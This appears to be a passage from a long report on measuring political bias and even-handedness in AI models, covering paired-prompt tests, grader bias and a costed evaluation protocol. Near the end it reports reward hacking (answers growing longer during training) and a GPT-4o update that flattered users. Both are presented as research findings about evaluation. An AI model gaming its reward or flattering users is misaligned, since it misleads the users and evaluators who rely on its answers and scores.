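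The two companies' graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the task, for example by saying only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude graded such pairs as failures. The graders therefore applied different standards of equal treatment despite having the same written instructions.

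A grader may also recognise one side's slant more easily than the other's. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Judging the quality of two essays is a different task, so these results don't prove that model graders are biased, but they are a reason to check the graders' judgements against those of people from both sides.

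### Scoring answers singly

OpenAI published its own test a month before Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each: liberal and emotionally charged, liberal and calm, neutral, conservative and calm, and conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 grades each answer by itself on five "axes" of bias:

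- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing to engage without a valid reason.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for two older models were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and it mostly appeared as personal opinions, uneven coverage or amplification of the user's stance.

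Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This is weak evidence of a political lean because the questions were not closely matched. The charged liberal question about family values accuses conservatives of using them as cover for taking away women's rights, while the conservative one asks why so many young women think children are a curse. One question may have been more provocative than the other.

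OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any sign of political bias. But OpenAI acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to one in 100 political responses could show bias under this estimate.

When answers are scored singly, uneven coverage counts as bias only if there are several legitimate viewpoints and the user has not asked for just one. This helps with factual questions, because a model that gives only the scientific view on vaccines and autism should not lose points. But the developer has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, a judgment the paired test does not require.

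### Training for consistency

A model can give equally long and helpful answers to opposing requests and still use harsher language about one side. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and then Christianity. It declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead offered some criticisms of particular laws and movements. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from abuse and colonialism to political authoritarianism.

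The test by Phan and colleagues uses 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles for the American left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. The model has to praise and criticise both subjects in each pair. One judge compares the two answers for uneven rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques, and gives a "sentiment consistency" score. Another rates how helpful each answer is on its own, and the average rating is the "helpfulness consistency" score. Phan and colleagues also ran several models on Anthropic's prompts.

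| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's prompts) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 treated opposing requests about equally well by Anthropic's measure, yet their rhetoric was often uneven. Some of that unevenness may be fair. Socialism and capitalism, for example, have different histories, so accurate criticisms of them will differ in content and perhaps in severity. The sentiment judge has to separate those differences from bias.

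The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score is an average. If the judge's three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that gets 100 for every left-wing subject and 0 for every right-wing one scores 50, the same as a model that gets 50 for everything.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, with about 500 prompts for each measure. For every topic in the sentiment training, they had Gemini write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Qwen earned the highest balance reward when its answer fell halfway between the two. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that Qwen could not earn a high reward by hedging. For example, with invented scores, a perfectly balanced refusal earns 1 × 0 = 0, while a helpful answer with a slight slant earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Adding the scores would have given the refusal 1.

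A prompt alone did not make Claude models treat opposing requests equally. When Phan and colleagues gave the models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

The main weakness of the training is that it relies on the midpoint between Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning answers. If the left-leaning answers are milder, the midpoint is off-centre and the trained model will be too. Phan and colleagues also accept that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus view. They say the training affects only positions contested between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone, but this is true only if the developer chooses topics that are contested.

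### The same request in sixteen languages

These tests are almost entirely in English and about American politics. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model puts the middle of a debate in the same place in every language. The study tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and health care.

For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. They trained a simple classifier to tell the "for" passages from the "against" ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two. Their average position is the model's "neutral point". Because the model wrote the passages that set both ends of the line, the researchers did not need their own definition of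 the centre.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together or reversed on another, so a developer cannot fix the problem with a single correction per language. Different models tended to shift in the same direction, so switching to another company's model would not help a user much.

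However, only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% was between passages on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model, and it came mostly from differences in the wording of the request. An evaluator who tries only one wording therefore learns little about a model's usual behaviour.

Translation may also explain part of the language effect, because all the models received the same translated phrases. To check this, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms within a language, which moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A different translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a synonym swap did to explain the whole language effect.

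The study then used a judge model to grade 12,318 pairs of "for" and "against" passages, much as Anthropic does. The judge found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, and these favoured the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side (about 13.3% of all pairs against 1.2%). All 11 models favoured the "pro" side more often. Pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were uneven most often, with only 60% to 75% judged even-handed. Models hedged more when arguing the "con" side and refused to argue it nearly three times as often as the "pro" side.

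"Pro" means support for whatever position was named in the prompt, such as environmental policies, so the figure does not directly measure a left-wing lean. In American terms, though, the left tends to favour the "pro" side on the three worst topics. Some of the opposing prompts were also poorly matched. One template is a request to summarise the main arguments opposing the topic, which for gender becomes a request for arguments against gender equality. Many people oppose particular gender policies, but few would say that they oppose equality, so there is more reason to hedge on that request than on its counterpart.

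The measured unevenness also depended on the judge. Three judge models from different developers rated the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That range is wider than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test. However, the judges agreed on which topics were least even-handed and which side the models favoured.

### What partisans see

A developer could instead ask people to judge a model's answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises a study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers side by side without knowing which models had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, and saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral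 and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford GSB, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

How slanted people find a report depends on their own politics, as Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed in 1985. They played pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television news reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side and would turn neutral viewers against it, which psychologists now call the hostile media effect. The groups disagreed about what a fair report would have contained, and each remembered more negative than positive references to its own side. The students who knew most about the crisis saw the most bias.

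Suppose *s* is a text's real slant, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right, and *h* is the size of the hostile media effect. Left-wing readers perceive a slant of *s* + *h*, and right-wing readers perceive *s* − *h*. If *h* is 2, a balanced text, with an *s* of 0, looks like +2 to the left and −2 to the right. It would fail a test that required both sides to be satisfied. To make the text look balanced to right-wing readers, a developer would have to slant it to the right by 2, and left-wing readers would then see a slant of +4.

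Averaging the two groups' ratings recovers *s* only if the effect is equally strong on both sides. We can't assume that it is. For example, if one party has spent years complaining about biased technology companies, its supporters may well have a larger *h*.

In the American study, the Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans' because the hostile media effect should have led Democrats to see the answers as more conservative than they were. If Democrats still saw the answers as leaning left, the real slant was larger than the effect. Republicans' ratings alone would not show this. Even so, a Democrat may recognise an answer as left-leaning without thinking it unfair or inaccurate.

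The researchers also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers more ambivalent and reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans. Ambivalence suits a question like whether to legalise assisted dying, but it would produce false balance on a question the evidence has settled, and readers might like it just as much there.

Comparing texts is less vulnerable to the hostile media effect than rating them one at a time. If a reader's politics shift the perceived slant of two answers by the same amount, the shift cancels out when the reader compares them. Side-by-side ratings can therefore rank models by slant more reliably than they can identify the political centre. Asking opponents of assisted dying whether a statement of their own view is fair also avoids some of the effect, since they are not rating the space given to the other side.

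### Two good essays, one baseless claim

Suppose a test pairs the request "Write a persuasive essay arguing that childhood vaccines do not cause autism" with "Write a persuasive essay arguing that childhood vaccines cause autism." A model writes two fluent essays of equal length. The second relies on parents' stories and a retracted 1998 paper, and leaves out the large studies that found no link. A grader finds the essays similarly helpful, so the pair passes.

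Another model writes the first essay. In reply to the second request, it explains why some parents believe in a link, then says that large studies have looked for one and not found it. The grader finds the first answer more helpful as a persuasive essay, so the pair fails. The test therefore ranks this model below the one that misleads its reader.

Anthropic's grading instructions do not clearly prevent this. They list accuracy as a criterion for explanations, analysis and advice, but list evidence and persuasiveness for arguments and opinions. A grader that applied the evidence criterion strictly might detect that no good studies supported the second essay, but it would then mark the pair as uneven. The model could raise its score only by making the baseless essay look better supported.

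If 5% of the pairs in a test set one well-supported claim against one baseless claim, a model that is honest about the evidence can't score above 95%. A score of 99% would then be a sign of false balance, but it would be a good result on a test with no such pairs. To interpret the score, readers have to look at the prompts, which Anthropic has published.

### What the test is good for

The best defence of the paired-prompt test is that it measures how well a model helps each side, not which side is right. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay knows that it will be one-sided, and students and debaters need to practise arguing for views they reject. Similarly, a public defender should work equally hard for every client, which doesn't imply that all clients are equally innocent. The comparison is weaker outside court, because a lawyer faces an opponent and a judge, whereas a parent may read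 one essay about vaccines and never see the opposing one.

The test also doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right. People who disagree about assisted dying can still agree that one essay is thorough and the other is three vague sentences. On an open moral question, that difference is a fault either way. Llama 4's score of 66% points to a problem that its users would have had trouble noticing, because they read answers one at a time.

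Anthropic does not present the test as a complete measure of political fairness. It says that other measures might give quite different results and that political bias has no agreed definition. It also lists accuracy as a separate aim. Buyers and journalists may overlook these caveats and consider only the 99% figure.

Most of the prompts also ask for something other than a report. A model might write equally good essays for and against assisted dying, but then summarise the debate using supporters' best argument and a weak one from opponents. To test reporting, an evaluator should use requests such as "Why do some people support legalising assisted dying?" and "Why do some people oppose it?"

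### Separating open from settled pairs

Before running the test, evaluators should sort the pairs by whether the question is open or settled, using the panels and evidence lists described for moral and factual claims. They should write each request in at least ten wordings and in every language the product supports, and report results separately for each language.

For open questions, graders compare the two answers in both orders, without knowing which model wrote them. The graders should include people from both sides and at least one model from another developer. Skilled human writers should answer the same requests as a baseline, because human graders agree only 85% of the time, so not all good pairs will be rated even. *S* is the share of the model's pairs that graders rate even, *S*ₕ is the same share for the human writers, and *a* and *b* are the shares of the model's pairs that favour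 each side. The model passes if *S* ≥ *S*ₕ − *d* and |*a* − *b*| ≤ *e*, where *d* and *e* are margins chosen in advance.

Suppose that human writers score 92% and both margins are three percentage points. The results below are invented.

| | Even pairs | Favour supporters | Favour opponents | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 9% | 1% | 8 points | Fails |
| Model Y | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 points | Passes |

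Anthropic's published score would be 90% for both models. Only the difference between the last two shares shows that, when Model X treats the sides unequally, it nearly always favours supporters of assisted dying.

For settled questions, evaluators should ignore symmetry and grade each answer for accuracy. A model may still explain why people believe a baseless claim, or write a speech for a character who believes it, but readers should be able to tell that the evidence is against the claim.

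## Combining the criteria in one evaluation

A model that gives supporters and opponents of assisted dying equally vague answers can pass a test of equal treatment. Both groups might still reject the answers, and readers might learn nothing about the evidence, so an evaluator needs several criteria. The evaluator must also choose the margins in this table, and should do so in advance.

| What is measured | Who judges | Passes if | Catches | Misses |
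|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A separate panel for each group of holders | Acceptance is within 10 points of that for their own side's statements | Caricature | Omitted views, flattery |
| Version | Evaluators with the sources | Each argument has the right source, and both sides get comparable versions | Weak men, iron men | Omitted views |
| Coverage | Evaluators with a list of views from people | The score is within 0.10 of human summaries | Omission | Caricature |
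| Validity | The same evaluators | The score is within 0.10 of human summaries | Invented views | Omission |
| Readers' estimates of expert agreement | General readers | Their error is clearly below that of people who read nothing, and within 5 points of that of people told the survey result | False balance on facts | Unfairness on values |
| Weights | Evaluators with a list of well-supported claims | Each weight has a named basis, and no listed claim lacks one | Unsupported "most" or "extreme" | What readers believe afterwards |
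| Common ground | General readers, then the holders' panels | 80% of every panel accepts the sentence and what readers infer from it | False agreement | Shared beliefs the answer never mentions |
| Equal treatment | People from both sides, and model graders | Even pairs are within 3 points of human writers' share, and neither side leads by more than 3 points | Better answers for one side | Equal vagueness, equal inaccuracy |

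### Two answers, scored

Suppose two models answer the question "What do the sides say about assisted dying?" in 300 words each. All the results below are invented.

Answer A is a smooth summary. It says supporters value choice, with some limiting it to the dying and others including anyone whose suffering is unbearable. It says opponents follow religious teaching or want doctors to prolong life at any cost. It adds that "experts are divided" and that "both sides believe in dying with dignity".

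Answer B uses the five-paragraph statement drafted on the churches' model. It adds two more views held by supporters, the changes in Canadian and Oregon law, and the results of a survey of experts.

| Test | Pass mark | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by supporters | 61% | 80% | 72% |
| Accepted by religious opponents | 61% | 78% | 69% |
| Accepted by disability-rights opponents | 61% | 28% | 50% |
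| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Validity | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Readers' average error | 13 points or less | 25 points | 11 points |
| Common ground, lowest panel | 80% | 12% | 86% |
| Even pairs under swapped requests | 89% | 96% | 91% |

**Acceptance.** Each panel accepts 71% of statements by its own side, so the pass mark, set 10 points lower, is 61%. Answer A scores 80% and 78% with two of the panels but only 28% with the disability-rights campaigners, whose view it leaves out. Averaging the three scores would hide this low score, because the average of 62% is above the pass mark.

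**Coverage and validity.** The evaluators' list has eight views. Answer A gives four, of which three are on the list, so its coverage is 3/8 and its validity is 3/4. Answer B gives five, all on the list, so its coverage is 5/8 and its validity is 5/5. Human summaries average 0.60 for coverage and 0.95 for validity.

**Readers' estimates.** In the invented survey, 90% of palliative-care specialists agree that drugs cannot relieve every dying patient's pain, and 45% agree that legalisation itself tends to widen eligibility. Answer A's readers are off by 33 points on the first claim and 17 on the second, an average of 25. People who read nothing are off by an average of 24.5, so reading Answer A did not improve estimates of expert opinion. People who were told the survey results are off by 8, which sets the pass mark at 8 + 5 = 13. Answer B passes, because its readers are off by 11 points on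 each claim. Its readers also better recognise that specialists agree more with the first claim than the second. The actual gap is 45 points, and the average estimates differ by 32 points among Answer B's readers (81% and 49%) and by 6 among Answer A's (58% and 52%).

**Swapped requests.** This test needs many answers from each model. Of 400 pairs from the model behind Answer A, 384 are even, 10 favour supporters and 6 favour opponents. That is 96% even, with a difference of 1 point (4/400) between the two sides. The other model has 364, 22 and 14, or 91% even and a difference of 2 points. Human writers reach 92%, so both models pass, and the model behind Answer A does better despite being vaguer.

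### Where the criteria conflict

Half of the disability-rights panel rejects Answer B. Suppose 18% of the panel rejects it only because of the sentence saying that Oregon still requires a terminal illness. These members oppose legalisation because they expect eligibility to widen, and the sentence weakens their case. Without it, acceptance might rise to 68% and the answer would pass, but readers would lose a relevant fact.

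The panel shouldn't have a veto over facts. Evaluators can first ask panel members to judge the description of their own view, then show them the whole answer and ask whether anything in it is insulting or false. Someone outside the panel then checks any fact they dispute. The answer also has to correct both sides by the same standard, so if it includes supporters' claim that such laws always stay narrow, it should cite Canada as a counterexample.

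Covering more views in an answer of fixed length leaves less room to explain each one. If Answer B uses 100 of its 300 words for evidence and common ground, its five views get 40 words each. Covering all eight would leave 25 words each, and people who accept a 40-word statement of their view may reject a 25-word one. In conversation, a model can ease this problem by naming each less common view in a clause and offering to explain it. Those views would count towards coverage, although the people who hold them might not feel well represented.

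A sentence can score well on recognition but badly on the common-ground test. Almost everyone accepts "both sides believe in dying with dignity", which may partly explain why supporters and religious opponents prefer Answer A to Answer B. Rewriting the sentence to say what each side means by dignity would remove the false agreement but might lower both panels' acceptance.

### Average or minimum

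To average the tests in the table, an evaluator can divide each result by its pass mark and cap the score at 1. For readers' error, where lower is better, the evaluator divides the pass mark by the result instead. Answer A then scores 1, 1, 0.46, 0.75, 0.88, 0.52, 0.15 and 1, an average of 0.72. Answer B scores 0.82 on the disability-rights panel and 1 on everything else, an average of 0.98.

An answer that fails five of the eight tests can still have a respectable-looking average of 0.72. An answer that scores 1 on seven tests and 0.15 on common ground would average 0.89. If an answer leaves readers wrongly believing that opponents want patients to choose when they die, good coverage doesn't correct that belief.

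The opposite rule is to require a pass on every test. This rejects both answers and, for Answer B, shows which panel needs attention. But it can also reject good answers by chance. If a good answer has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it passes all eight only 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power). Retesting only the failures helps good answers but also gives bad ones another chance to pass, so evaluators should set the rule for retests beforehand.

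An average is better for a developer comparing dozens of versions of a model, because it shows small improvements. Requiring a pass on every test is better for deciding whether to release a model or advertise its answers as faithful. In either case, evaluators should publish the separate scores, because even the score on one criterion can depend on how they average it. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied half of the opinion groups on a question about Russia as an ally, but those groups contained only 7% of the participants. On gay conversion therapy, it satisfied two of the 13 groups, but those two contained 82% of the participants.

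### How far to trust a model grader

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted participants' ratings, which is the closest test of whether a model can stand in for a panel. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 when using the average of each participant's ratings of the other seven answers as the prediction.

Gemini also received those seven ratings. In a pilot with 250 ratings, its error was 0.64 with the person's ratings and written view, and 1.05 with only the written view. It did badly without ratings from people, which is the case where a grader would save the most money.

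Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the grader as a first filter to choose the best four to six candidates for a human panel. Five of the grader's top six models were also in people's top six, but with only eight models, a random choice would match 4.5 on average. The grader's top four included three of people's top four, compared with an average of two by chance.

Graders also have political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three graders on control texts, using a scale on which positive scores mean left-leaning. Their average scores were +50.1 for a clearly left-leaning text, −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one and +15.5 for a balanced one. The test used only one text of each kind, so the balanced one may really have leaned left. But the graders agreed closely on its score, so if the score reflects a bias, they share it, and adding more graders would not have removed it.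 Agreement was much weaker when Vlahos and colleagues had four models rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality. All four gave the same rating only 24% of the time, although they seldom disagreed about which way an article leaned.

The evidence on whether graders favour their own writing is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer themselves. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Using panels of graders from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

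Some apparent self-preference may be error, since a model that cannot solve a problem is also likely to miss mistakes in its own solution. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this, the effect almost vanished on a set of mathematics problems but remained for most models on a multiple-choice exam. Grok rated the encyclopedia it had written as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by a smaller margin than the other graders did.

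A general preference for model-written text would be a bigger problem here. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed 21,828 choices between descriptions written by people and by models. Models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, but each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. A grader with this preference would pass the model's statement too easily in the recognition test.

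Nobody seems to have tested graders on views that are rare in their training text, such as the case for helping healthy old people who are tired of life to die. Graders will probably make mistakes on such views, because a grader that learned about a view from outsiders may mistake their version for the one its supporters hold. In the study of comments on regulations, the two graders disagreed about labor groups' unusual demands.

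Graders do better on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a grader decided whether a response broke one specific rule. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. This suggests giving graders the narrow questions and handling broader ones another way.

| Criterion | Work a grader can do | Work that needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Reject obvious caricatures early | Holders' acceptance and objections |
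| Version | Find each argument's stated source | Confirming that the source makes the argument |
| Coverage and validity | Match an answer's views to a list | Making the list, checking a sample of matches |
| Readers' estimates | None | All of it |
| Weights | Mark phrases and look for a named basis | Judging whether the basis supports the phrase |
| Common ground | Find sentences that claim agreement | Readers' inferences, holders' verdicts |
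| Equal treatment | Flag refusals and large differences in length | Judging quality, from both sides |

Even matching views to a list needs checking. Fu and colleagues gave small models paraphrased views to match with the originals. The best model got every match right in 82% of cases, compared with 94% for a text-similarity program trained for the task.

The example verdicts in a grader's prompt can also bias its judgments. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that when most of the examples were acceptances, the grader's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 points higher than people's. Examples that leaned equally far towards rejection had almost no effect. The task was judging answers about videos, but an evaluator of moral reports should still balance the examples.

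*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, took some practical precautions. It used a grader from a company whose models it wasn't testing, repeated the scoring with a second grader, hid the countries' names to see whether the scores changed, and compared the grader with human annotators.

That last comparison needs a fair baseline. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied graders of software documentation. On items that people disputed, a grader can seem to match the panel's median better than people match each other, partly because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. So they left out one human rater at a time and measured how well that person matched the median of the others. By this standard, the best graders from earlier studies fell short of people overall, and three frontier models from 2026 were not consistently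 better.

Evaluators should make this comparison separately for each panel. Wu and Bodhwani show why with an example of two equally sized groups, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose an option. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong by 60 points about each group but exactly right about the total.

### When developers train on the measure

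A measure that works as a test may stop working once a developer rewards a model for scoring well on it. Fu and colleagues saw this happen with coverage. When they left out the reward for distinct perspectives, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, which they describe as reward hacking. Coverage was about the same as with the full reward (53.9 against 54.6 on questions with five listed views), but the share of distinct views was lower (91.4% against 97.7%). Rewarding distinctness as heavily as coverage raised that share to 99.0% but lowered coverage to 43.7. Their final version weighted coverage five times as heavily as distinctness.

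Human approval is no safer as a target. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery. A model rewarded when a position's holders accept its description of their view might similarly learn to leave out whatever they dislike hearing about themselves.

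A model could also game the other criteria, for example by claiming only trivial common ground or making all its answers equally dull. Developers who train on some of these measures should keep others for testing only, with topics, graders and panels that played no part in training. A cheap grader can supply the training reward if people who have never seen the model's earlier answers carry out the final test.

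### A protocol and its cost

Researchers have tried parts of this evaluation. American panels have rated how well models' answers represent them, readers of news articles have estimated expert agreement, and Anthropic has graded responses to paired requests. As far as published work shows, nobody has asked people who hold a position to compare a current model's statement of it with statements by their own side, measured what readers of a chatbot's answer believe about expert agreement, or tested claims of common ground by checking what readers infer from them. Nobody appears to have applied all the criteria together either, so the steps below are a proposal.

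1. Evaluators choose a topic, separate its settled questions from its open ones, and publish the pass marks and the rule for retests.
2. They ask 300 people for their views and reasons, add positions that organisations have published, and merge duplicates. With 300 people, the chance of missing a view that one person in a hundred holds is about 5%.
3. Ten knowledgeable writers summarise the dispute under the model's word limit and answer a sample of the paired requests.
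4. The evaluators collect answers from the model as customers get it, system prompt included. They ask as a user with no stated opinion, as a supporter and as an opponent, because Mundada and colleagues found that coverage falls when users reveal a belief.
5. Two graders from other companies do the matching and marking. People check a random tenth of the results and every case where the graders differ.
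6. General readers estimate expert agreement, and others write down what they infer from each claim of common ground.
7. Three panels of 160 holders judge the model's statement of their view, five statements by their own side, some deliberate caricatures, and the claims of common ground.

With 160 holders judging all six statements, the difference between the acceptance rates for the model's statements and for their own side's is uncertain by about eight points either way. A panel of that size would rarely fail a statement as good as the holders' own, or pass one that is 20 points worse.

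| Part, for one topic | People | Minutes each | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing views | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Holders' panels | 480 | 30 | 240 |
| Estimating expert agreement, three groups | 660 | 10 | 110 |
| Inferring from claims of common ground | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Judging 40 pairs, one person from each side | 80 judgments | 10 | 13 |

The total is 423 hours, which would cost about $5,500 at $13 an hour, the rate Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid. A recruitment platform's fee of one third would raise that to $7,300, and ten writers working four hours each at $60 an hour would add $2,400. One topic would therefore cost roughly $10,000, excluding the evaluators' own salaries. Ten topics would cost about $100,000 and supply 400 pairs, enough to measure the difference between the sides to within about three points.

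Testing a second model on the same topic would cost about half as much, because evaluators can reuse the list of views, the human summaries and two of the three groups of readers. The estimate is least certain for small groups. A survey company can easily find 160 supporters of assisted dying, but evaluators would probably have to recruit disability-rights campaigners through their organisations and pay them more.
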